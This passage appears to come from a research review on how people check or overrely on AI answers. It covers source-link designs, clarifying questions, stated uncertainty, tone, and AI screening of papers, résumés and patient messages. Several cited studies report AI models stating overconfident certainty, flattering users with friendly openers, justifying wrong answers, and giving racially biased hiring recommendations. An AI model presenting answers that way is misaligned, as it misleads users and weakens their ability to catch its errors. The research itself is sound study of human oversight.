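Kambhamettu and colleagues designed attribution gradients to give readers more evidence without a large jump in effort at any step. When a reader clicks a cited sentence, it splits into single claims. Selecting a claim brings up coloured bars that show how many excerpts are for and against it, and whether each source offers its own evidence or cites someone else's. The reader can view the excerpts there, or open the PDF at the highlighted passage with a short explanation beside it. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that paper too.

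Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes with this design and ten with a strong alternative, ChatDOC, a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers and linked to passages in them. With each tool, they reviewed the evidence for one claim and then rewrote the claim from memory to reflect what they had found.

Participants opened excerpts in the source a median of 20 times with attribution gradients, and opened a median of two papers with ChatDOC. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the 20 excerpts may come from only a few papers. Participants did look at the original text more often with attribution gradients, and some went on to read other parts of the papers.

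Their rewritten claims were also better. A doctoral student who did not know which tool each person had used gave an average overall grade of 4.00 to claims written with attribution gradients and 2.87 to those written with ChatDOC (p = 0.004). The claims written with attribution gradients were more specific, more faithful to the evidence and more often correct, though they did not contain significantly more evidence. Eight participants included evidence on both sides of a claim, six of them while using attribution gradients. With ChatDOC, readers had to think to ask for contrary evidence, and one participant felt that the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

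Participants also remembered more of the evidence with the attribution gradients interface, scoring 51.3% on a recall test compared with 17.3% without it. The test items came from that interface, which gave it an advantage.

Kambhamettu and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of a benefit than PaperTrail did, but the tasks differed. The researchers told participants to examine the evidence, whereas the NASA staff had a text to finish and could treat checking as optional. The researchers' prototype was also too slow for a real search engine, so they prepared the evidence in advance and fetched some papers by hand. The experiment shows that readers can learn more once they decide to check, but it doesn't show that the design would lead them to check.

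### When checking is worth the time

The earlier rule for opening an abstract also applies to source links, with the chance of finding a mistake split into two parts. A reader should check when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong in a way that would change her decision, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* is the time she would lose to the error, and *c* is the time the check takes.

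Suppose an AI tool reports the number of patients in each of the researcher's 100 papers, and 3% of its answers are wrong enough to change her decision. As before, wrongly rejecting a paper is as bad for her as losing 100 minutes, and keeping a useless one is as bad as losing 20. Checking an answer takes one minute and reveals 80% of errors. Theta's users spent about that much longer on a question when they opened a link (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08).

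If the answer makes her want to reject the paper, checking saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4 minutes, so it is worth the minute it takes. Checking saves only 0.03 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.48 minutes if the answer makes her want to keep the paper, so she should skip it. Now suppose the link opens at the right passage and a check takes 15 seconds.

| Where the link opens | Time per check | Error rate above which to check a rejection | Error rate above which to check a paper she would keep |
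|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the paper | 60 seconds | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| At the passage | 15 seconds | 0.31% | 1.56% |

At an error rate of 3%, every answer is now worth checking. At 15 seconds each, checking all 100 would take 25 minutes, which fits into her hour. If each check took a minute, the 70 rejections alone would take 70 minutes.

The researcher doesn't know the true error rate, so she has to act on a guess. If she concludes from the neat links beside each answer that only one answer in 200 is wrong, she will expect a one-minute check on a rejection to save her 0.005 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.4 minutes, and she will stop checking. She would then lose an average of 1.4 minutes per rejection because of the links, even though the answers are the same.

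This model can explain some of the low rates of checking without assuming that people are careless. Kim and colleagues paid participants the same amount however many questions they got right, so checking took a minute and didn't increase their pay. The model is less able to explain why some people never checked and others always did, since it predicts that the decision will vary with the answer. But Theta's questions were all about equally difficult and equally unimportant, so someone who weighed the effort of checking against the risk of an error once could reasonably have done the same thing each time. To separate habit from calculation, an experiment would need to vary the consequences of a wrong answer for the same person.

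### Cheaper checks and added reassurance

The model also helps distinguish interface changes that make checking easier from those that only make it seem less necessary. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of its answers contained planted errors. One group checked the answers against the full PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose important words best matched the answer. A third saw an AI-written explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

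Paragraphs from the source and explanations from the AI both saved readers time. Readers given the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those given the full PDF, but readers given the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The paragraphs made checking quicker and left the judgement to the reader. The explanations saved time partly by giving readers another reason to agree. The prompt had asked the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained the error instead.

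A triage tool can make checking easier by showing the source passage beside the answer, opening the PDF at the highlighted sentence, or previewing the passage when the reader hovers over a link. Sorting excerpts into those for and against a claim also saves readers the effort of searching for contrary evidence, if the sorting is accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation because people were slightly less likely to open links when they had an explanation to read, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.086).

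Readers who follow a link to the top of a long document still have to find the relevant passage, so such links may reassure readers more than they help them. The evidence for adding more links is mixed. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58% of people with five links per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those with one link. But five links also gave people more targets to hover over by accident, and a glance at a web address reveals little about whether the page supports the answer.

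A short passage can also mislead readers if the sentence that limits the claim is elsewhere in the paper. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people overrelied more on complex answers, and suggest sending readers to the whole document for those. A researcher checking a summary of a study of reminders can confirm the number of patients from one sentence, but she may need the six-month results and the paragraph on dropouts to learn whether the reminders kept working.

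## Clarifying questions, stated uncertainty and tone

Readers decide whether to follow a source link before they have seen the source, so their decision depends partly on how the assistant has behaved. It may have asked a clarifying question before answering, said it was unsure, or written three friendly paragraphs when one sentence was enough. The answer can be equally accurate in each case, but experiments have found that people check it more carefully in some cases than in others.

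### Why assistants ask first

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user before answering. If the researcher requests "trials of text-message reminders", for example, it is unclear whether she would include reminders sent through an app. The assistant can ask her, or it can guess and risk sorting a dozen papers incorrectly.

In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) tested whether people prefer documents that a model writes after asking them questions. People requested a short document, such as a letter or memo, and answered three questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. The model then wrote one version using their answers and another using only the original request. In 71 comparisons, people preferred the version with answers 41 times and the version without them 25 times, and had no preference five times.

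The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The reported p-value of 0.028 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives about 0.07. Only the model's instructions for the version with answers asked for "creative original insights", so the answers may not account for all of the preference. In the 36 cases where people revised one or both documents, the preference then narrowed to 18 against 13, so ordinary follow-up requests may recover much of what the questions provide. Still, 74% of participants agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways.

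According to Tix, the most widely available models in 2024 did not ask clarifying questions by default. Assistants now ask them more and more often, so it is more important to know how these questions affect what people do with the answer.

### A planted mistake after two questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., November 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Half got an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

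Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant had not stated. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the open preference was whether the participant wanted to install it or have someone else do it. The assistant could ask about the preference, but the requirement was already in a written brief that stayed on the screen.

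The researchers prepared the answers in advance, with one paragraph for each part. If the assistant had asked about a part, the paragraph for that part matched the participant's choice. Otherwise, the software picked one of the two options at random. Each participant saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a paragraph might recommend a lock that the buyer could install alone, as requested, but that took two weeks to arrive. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the brief, as the instructions told participants to do.

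Participants could ask for changes to any paragraph or accept the whole answer unchanged.

| Measure | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers whose mistake the participant named | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong answers whose mistake the participant later reported noticing | 50% | 40% |
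| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The differences in naming and noticing mistakes were not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.075), nor was the difference in general trust in the assistant. All the other differences in the table were significant.

Participants who answered clarifying questions accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Applying signal detection theory to the percentages in the table gives a d′ of 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, so the two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure of bias was 0 without questions and about −0.38 with them, which means that participants who answered questions were more ready to accept an answer.

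Some of that readiness was reasonable, because without clarifying questions each paragraph had an even chance of going against the participant's preference. Participants made requests about their preferences on 18% of wrong answers when there were no questions and on 11% when there were. That drop could account for up to about half of the 13-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers.

A comparison within the group that answered questions is harder to explain this way. Participants accepted the answer unchanged 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, which is close to the 39% in the group without questions. They also named the mistake less often when a question had covered its topic (23% against 37%). Both differences were significant (p = 0.019). Discussing the installation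 seems to have made people less likely to notice, or to mention, that the lock would arrive too late for it.

### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues explain the result with the theory of grounding, the process in which people in conversation ask, answer and acknowledge until they believe they understand one another well enough to go on. A completed exchange with an assistant may give the same impression of understanding. The user answers a question about installation, sees her answer reflected in the recommendation, and treats the installation as settled. She feels understood and takes that as a sign that the recommendation is correct, although it can reflect her preference perfectly and still miss the deadline.

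The questionnaires fit this account. People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, saw less need to double-check, and reported having fewer requirements to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, which suggests that they regarded this task as finished but did not think more highly of the assistant overall.

But the participants who were asked questions also got personalised text, as the researchers acknowledge. The paragraphs on the topics of the questions matched what the participant had just chosen, and people may review a paragraph that fits their choices more quickly even if no question came before it. Either the questions or the match could lead participants to accept more on those topics. Familiarity could also have shortened the review, because these participants had already thought about two of the three parts.

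An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some people answers personalised from a stored profile, without asking them anything, and asking others questions but ignoring their replies. The distinction matters less to a product team, since real assistants ask questions in order to personalise, but it would matter to a designer choosing a remedy. If the exchange itself causes the effect, the assistant could show which of the user's stated requirements it has checked and which it hasn't. If good fit causes it, a tool that learns a reader's preferences without asking questions would have the same problem.

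### From earbuds to abstracts

Suppose a screening assistant asks the researcher whether app reminders count and whether to include teenagers, then sorts her 100 abstracts. The experiment's result would carry over to this case only if several untested assumptions were true.

In the experiment, one exchange came before a single answer of about 200 words, but here it would come before 100 verdicts, so the feeling of being understood would have to last longer. It might fade by the tenth abstract, or it might lead her to accept the whole list at once.

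The effect would also have to extend to factual errors. The planted mistakes broke a requirement in the brief, and participants could find them without opening a source. A wrong verdict often comes from misreading the paper, such as mistaking a six-month trial for a six-week one. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error. If readers rarely catch factual errors anyway, there is little checking for clarifying questions to reduce.

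Finally, the experiment's results would apply to the researcher only if she behaved like people making imaginary purchases. She has more at stake than they did, because she knows that missing a trial would make her review worse. But two of every three answers in the experiment were wrong, and a tool that is nearly always right would give her less reason to be suspicious.

If the result does carry over, the researcher would check the app trials less carefully, although they need her attention most. A sensible assistant asks about borderline criteria, and wrong verdicts are most likely on borderline papers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the software itself run extra checks on whatever it has asked about.

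Clarifying questions can still do more good than harm. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and people accept its answers at the rates in the experiment. For every 100 answers, the questions would lead people to accept about 14 more right ones unchanged and 0.65 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile if one accepted mistake does less harm than about 22 unnecessary revisions, which is probably true of a mistake about earbuds but may not be true of a missed trial.

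### "I'm not sure, but…"

An assistant can also encourage checking by admitting doubt. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong.

One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which ones were wrong.

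| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half with general doubt | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General doubt had smaller, non-significant effects, though the two wordings did not differ significantly on these measures. People who saw first-person doubt still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

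The breakdown by answer suggests that the two wordings worked differently. When the AI's answer was wrong, people in the first-person group were correct 52.0% of the time if it carried the phrase and 43.6% if it did not, compared with 33.0% among people who never saw any doubt. More than half of the improvement therefore extended to answers without a warning. In the general group, the figures were 48.0% with the phrase and 32.8% without it, so the improvement was limited to answers that carried the phrase. Participants' explanations are consistent with this difference, as 20.7% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the general group. Readers may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the speaker is unreliable and "it's not clear" as a description of the question. These comparisons are exploratory, but they matter for triage, where the reader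 needs to know which verdicts to check.

Expressing doubt also has drawbacks. When the system's answer was right, doubt in general wording lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. Given that loss and the 15-point gain when the answer was wrong, an assistant should express general doubt only when an answer has at least a 43% chance of being wrong, if both kinds of error matter equally. First-person doubt made people want to use the system less (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without doubt). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that cues about uncertainty made people rate a model as less accurate and less useful, which made them more averse to its advice in general.

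The strength of the phrase also affects reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on answers to trivia questions. They relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% beginning "I'm sure it's". A model that uses such phrases loosely can therefore move readers from rejecting nearly all answers to accepting most of them.

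### Longer, surer and friendlier answers

Longer answers can persuade people even when the extra words contain nothing useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini were correct. The researchers varied the answers' stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and length. A long explanation from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words.

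People believed answers more when they were worded with more certainty. They also believed longer answers more, although the added length did not help them tell right from wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78% in a companion experiment.

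Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the cases in which the two agreed. People estimated more accurately whether the assistant was right, but their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In triage, a researcher who doubts an answer can check it by opening the paper.

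Confident wording may also discourage people from looking for faults. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Most explanations contained a planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). Trust was almost the same across the three, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7 respectively.

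The paper describes this as confident wording suppressing error detection. But the three percentages seem to include the explanations without flaws, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones overall. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections, which would again mean that it changed participants' readiness to object more than their ability to find errors. Moral judgements are also more open to dispute than facts such as the number of patients in a trial.

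A stated level of confidence can mislead in the same way as a confident tone. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. When they saw only the model's answer, their accuracy rose from about 63% to 69% and their confidence in themselves rose from 67% to 78%. When the model also stated its confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and their confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Adding the model's confidence therefore increased the gain in people's confidence by about 5 percentage points, but the gain in accuracy by only about 2.

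A friendly tone may also increase reliance on a chatbot's answers, even though it isn't evidence that they are right. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from GPT-4.1, which gave each person three right and three wrong answers. For about half of them, the chatbot had rewritten the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". People agreed with the friendly chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, even though they could search the web with one click. The friendly answers also had an added opening and a closing offer of more help, so their extra length could explain some of the effect.

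### What models do by default

These findings matter more because models do not always express doubt when they have reason to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured helpful, decisive answers and hedged little. It also describes an older study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

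Newer models do hedge. Park and colleagues studied explanations from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found markers of certainty in about 35% to 50% of the explanations and markers of doubt in 24% to 48%. Two of the three prompts asked for a level of certainty, so these figures overstate how often the models would express certainty or doubt without being asked.

Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer a higher confidence score when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, even though they were not right more often. The paper therefore recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a score. The researcher could paste "this trial had 2,000 patients" into a new chat and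 ask how likely it is to be true, though reading the relevant sentence in the trial paper would show whether the number is correct.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied ordinary conversations rather than experiments. They used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Chatbots' expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, slightly more with asking than with disputing. The data cannot show that the uncertainty caused the questions, because models may hedge most on topics that people would question anyway. The records also leave out clicks on sources and searches in another window.

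Almost a third of the answers in these conversations (31.9%) appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some platforms kept their sources in a separate field, so the true gap is smaller, but readers who wanted to check a phrase like "studies show" would often have had to ask for the sources first.

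## Include-or-reject suggestions in professional screening

A screening tool can label each document "include" or "reject" without a conversation. Researchers use such tools to choose papers, and employers use them to choose applicants. Doctors make a similar choice when they keep or discard software-drafted replies to patients. These professionals know more about their documents than the crowd workers in most reliance experiments, and they are accountable for the result, so they might respond better to a wrong suggestion.

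### Before, after or instead of a human decision

A tool can show its verdict before a person decides, show it afterwards as a second opinion, or use it to hide the documents it rejects. To compare these workflows, suppose 20 of the researcher's 100 abstracts belong on her list. The AI would wrongly reject two of the 20, papers A and B, and wrongly keep 22 irrelevant ones. Working alone, she would also wrongly reject two, papers B and C.

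| When the AI's verdict comes in | Abstracts she reads | Relevant papers she loses | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she decides | 100 | B, and perhaps A or C | B, and what she would have decided about A by herself |
| After she decides | 100 | B, and perhaps A or C | B, because she and the AI agree |
| As a filter | 40 | A, B and C | A and B, because she never sees them |

Only the filter fits into her hour, since reading 40 abstracts at a minute and a half each takes 60 minutes. She spends 33 of those minutes on the 22 abstracts the AI wrongly included, but they do no other harm because she rejects them after reading. She can't correct the AI's two wrong rejections because she never sees those abstracts.

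If she decides first and uses the AI as a second opinion, screening takes two and a half hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. The AI's verdict can lead her to keep paper C, but also to wrongly reject paper A. Seeing the verdict first can have the same effects, but leaves no record of what she would have decided alone. It also makes the AI a filter if she runs short of time and reads only the abstracts marked "include". Still, deciding first may not improve her decisions, as it did not help people in the arrest-prediction experiment choose when to follow the AI.

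### What accuracy tests leave out

People who write systematic reviews, which aim to find every relevant study on a question, have good reason to want a filter. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data in which a typical review had 2,928 records to screen and included only about 1% of them. At a minute and a half per abstract, screening them all would take 73 hours.

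Most research on AI screening measures how often a model's decisions match those of human experts. Kataoka and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 16,645 records from five collections of papers about sepsis. The model kept 94% to 100% of the relevant papers in each collection and missed four altogether. Using it would have spared people from reading 49% to 88% of the records.

A newer model can be a worse filter for someone who loses far more from missing a relevant paper than from reading an irrelevant one. The team tried nine more models on a separate collection, and none found more of the relevant papers than the 96.1% that Gemini 3.0 Flash had found. The most recent ones tended to keep fewer irrelevant papers but reject more relevant ones.

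These tests suit the filter workflow, where no one corrects the model's wrong rejections. They are much less informative when a person sees the model's verdict and can overrule it. A model with 96% recall could improve a careful screener's decisions or worsen a hurried one's, and only experiments with people can show which happens.

### Two early experiments with people

Two experiments from 2024 did include people, but both used now-obsolete models and neither showed them an include-or-reject verdict. In *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts so that a high school student could understand them. Thirteen master's students and 16 researchers then screened 20 papers on time pressure in software engineering, half with the original abstract and half with the simplified one.

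Screeners were right 69% of the time with both the original and the simplified abstracts. They spent 76 seconds on each simplified abstract and 86 on each original, which would save about 16 minutes over 100 abstracts. Some of that saving may come from length, because the simplified abstracts of the relevant papers were 14% shorter.

Huotala and colleagues also guarded against the model's likely error of dropping a word that readers need to screen the paper. They told the model which time-related term each simplified abstract had to contain and repeated the prompt until the term appeared. A product that simplifies abstracts for a new review could not use this safeguard, because no one would know in advance which word determines whether a paper is included.

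In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied a related task, labelling the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Four policy experts first drew up lists of topics. Two started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had produced, and they mostly grouped or removed these instead of adding their own. Their joint list had 12 topics, while the two experts without AI agreed on 27.

All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely, including policing and surveillance. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as uncommon, but the experts had assigned one of them, civil society advocacy, at a rate of 16.4% in the first set of interviews.

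The experts next labelled the paragraphs of four other interviews. They worked through 225 words a minute with the model's labels in front of them and 96 without. They also accepted 71% of the model's labels, whereas experts who had not seen the labels chose only 44% of them, an effect Choi and colleagues call anchoring.

Some of the extra agreement could be legitimate, because a label may remind an expert of a topic she would have overlooked. The study had no independent answer key to check this, and only one expert per condition for each interview. Still, the model's list of topics had already narrowed the experts' lists in the first stage, so anchoring could plausibly explain both results.

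### The AI as a check on people

In a second-opinion workflow, the AI's main use is to catch human mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) looks at how many it might catch. People and language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, separately screened the same titles and abstracts from six software engineering reviews, 1,044 papers in total. The researchers then examined every disagreement to find its cause.

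| | Model kept, people rejected | Model rejected, people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 59 | 49 |
| Attributed to human error | 1 | 4 |

The second opinion thus found only one paper that a person had wrongly rejected. By the researcher's time figures from earlier, rechecking 59 abstracts takes 88.5 minutes and rescuing one relevant paper saves 100 minutes, so the check would save only 11.5 minutes overall.

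In four of the reviews, at least two people had already resolved their differences over the screening, which left fewer mistakes for an AI to find. The wrongly rejected paper came from a review that one person had screened alone, as our researcher does. The count is a minimum because the human decisions served as the standard, so a paper that both the humans and the AI wrongly rejected would not appear as a disagreement.

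Screeners who defer to a model's suggestion to reject can lose relevant papers. In 45 cases, at least one model rejected a paper that people had rightly kept. Models often interpreted a term too narrowly or required the exact word. One did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, and models rejected papers about why women leave open-source projects because the abstracts lacked words such as "participation". A researcher looking for "reminders" could lose a trial of "text-message prompts" in the same way.

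Models also included papers they should have rejected. One kept a study of people managing type 1 diabetes in a review of women in open-source software, because the abstract mentioned open-source insulin software. In another review, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated nearly any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that the study had taken place in industry. Keeping every paper that either of two models selected would have left 228 of 445 papers, while the human screener chose 33. Requiring three models to agree reduced the number to 43.

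Mäntylä and colleagues recommend testing whether a model interprets a review's key terms correctly before using it, running several models, and concentrating human checks on borderline papers. They have not yet tested whether this advice improves reviews.

### Showing evidence and hiding the verdict

Kataoka and colleagues' browser extension combines all three workflows. For each title and abstract, the model estimates the probability that the paper belongs in the review, gives its reasons and highlights the passages it used as evidence. Its instructions are to include a paper when the case is unclear. A screener who opens the abstract sees the probability and the highlighted passages, and can accept or overrule the judgement.

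A filter can use the same probabilities. The user sets the inclusion threshold with a slider, and the screen shows how many papers would be included and how many rejected. She can see exactly how much reading each setting would save but not how many relevant papers she would lose, so she may be tempted to set the threshold too high.

For full papers, the extension hides more of the AI's output. By default, it highlights the AI's evidence in one colour, without showing whether a passage counts for or against including the paper, and hides the verdict and probability until the team ends its blind review. The highlights help a screener find the relevant page, but she has to reach her own conclusion. They can still steer her, since the model selects only two to five passages and she may skip the rest of the paper.

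Hiding the verdict is especially valuable when two people screen each paper. If each would miss 10% of relevant papers, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if an AI wrongly rejects 5% of relevant papers, and each screener sees its verdicts and accepts 60% of those rejections, both will drop 0.6 × 0.6 × 5% = 1.8% of relevant papers through the AI's mistakes alone. During abstract screening, the extension's blind setting hides colleagues' decisions but not the AI's, so two screeners who agree may both be following the AI's verdict.

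Kataoka and colleagues have measured the model's accuracy on abstracts but not yet on full papers. They did not test how people respond to the probabilities, reasons or highlights.

### Biased recommendations about job applicants

Hiring research tests more directly how far people follow a verdict. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. All the applicants were men. Two were White and qualified, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian and equally qualified, and one was plainly unqualified.

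Participants did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had generated but participants believed came from an AI. Some recommendations were neutral, some had a moderate racial bias modelled on real language models, and some favoured one group every time. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager.

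| Recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI or received neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted slightly only when the advice was completely biased.

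In the 90% figure, "favouring White applicants" means leaving out one non-White applicant, because anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose three of the four qualified ones. Participants could not reject a whole group. They also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the qualified applicants were equally good and only its recommendation separated them. People might resist more when the AI recommends someone clearly worse.

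In real hiring, applicants are often equally qualified, and software often chooses between them. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés and let them decline to choose. When one applicant was better qualified, larger and newer models usually picked that applicant, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. When both had the same qualifications, the models did not reliably decline, so a recruiter could see one applicant recommended over the other when the résumés gave no grounds for it.

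Each such recommendation looks reasonable by itself, so a recruiter who checks every one against the two résumés will find nothing wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares the selection rates of different groups across many decisions, and no single screening page displays those rates.

Wilson and colleagues also examined whether people became less biased if they first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift depended on the status of the job, so it does not show that the test made people follow the AI less.

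Doubting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI always recommended non-White applicants. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI's bias matched common stereotypes, but their choices changed by 49.3% on average when the bias went against those stereotypes. Participants' stated views of the advice were a poor guide to its effect on them, as with the shoppers who underrated the influence of AI summaries.

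### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors have more training than most participants in the hiring study, and their mistakes can harm patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately.

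The course therefore did not fully protect these physicians. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Having errors in half the cases may also have kept the physicians more alert than rarer errors would have.

An earlier experiment on mammograms, which Sánchez also reviews, found that experienced readers were misled less often by wrong suggestions, but still often. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

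An AI's failure to mark something can also do harm. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The readers could see the whole image, just as a researcher can see the sentences a highlighter has left unmarked. Both studies concern images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

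Experiments don't always find overreliance. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access therefore missed most of the possible improvement. The trial did not measure why, though Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

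### Drafts that doctors mostly ignore

Studies of everyday practice usually find low use of AI suggestions. Many American hospitals let patients send messages through an online portal, and some now have a language model draft the doctor's reply. The doctor can start from the draft or from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, including several pilots with GPT-4 in working clinics.

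Clinicians used 12% of the AI drafts in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from 35 studies of AI drafts that clinicians in real pilots seldom used them and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

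A low rate of use is not necessarily underreliance, because discarding a vague, wordy or wrong draft is the correct decision. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a large study of portal messages in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave physicians more editing to do. A doctor has little reason to spend a minute fixing a four-paragraph draft if writing a two-sentence reply takes 30 seconds.

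Any time savings are uncertain across the pilots. In one that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians spent as long reading and writing as before but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In another, doctors with drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. Starting from a draft may feel easier than starting from nothing, even when it takes as long.

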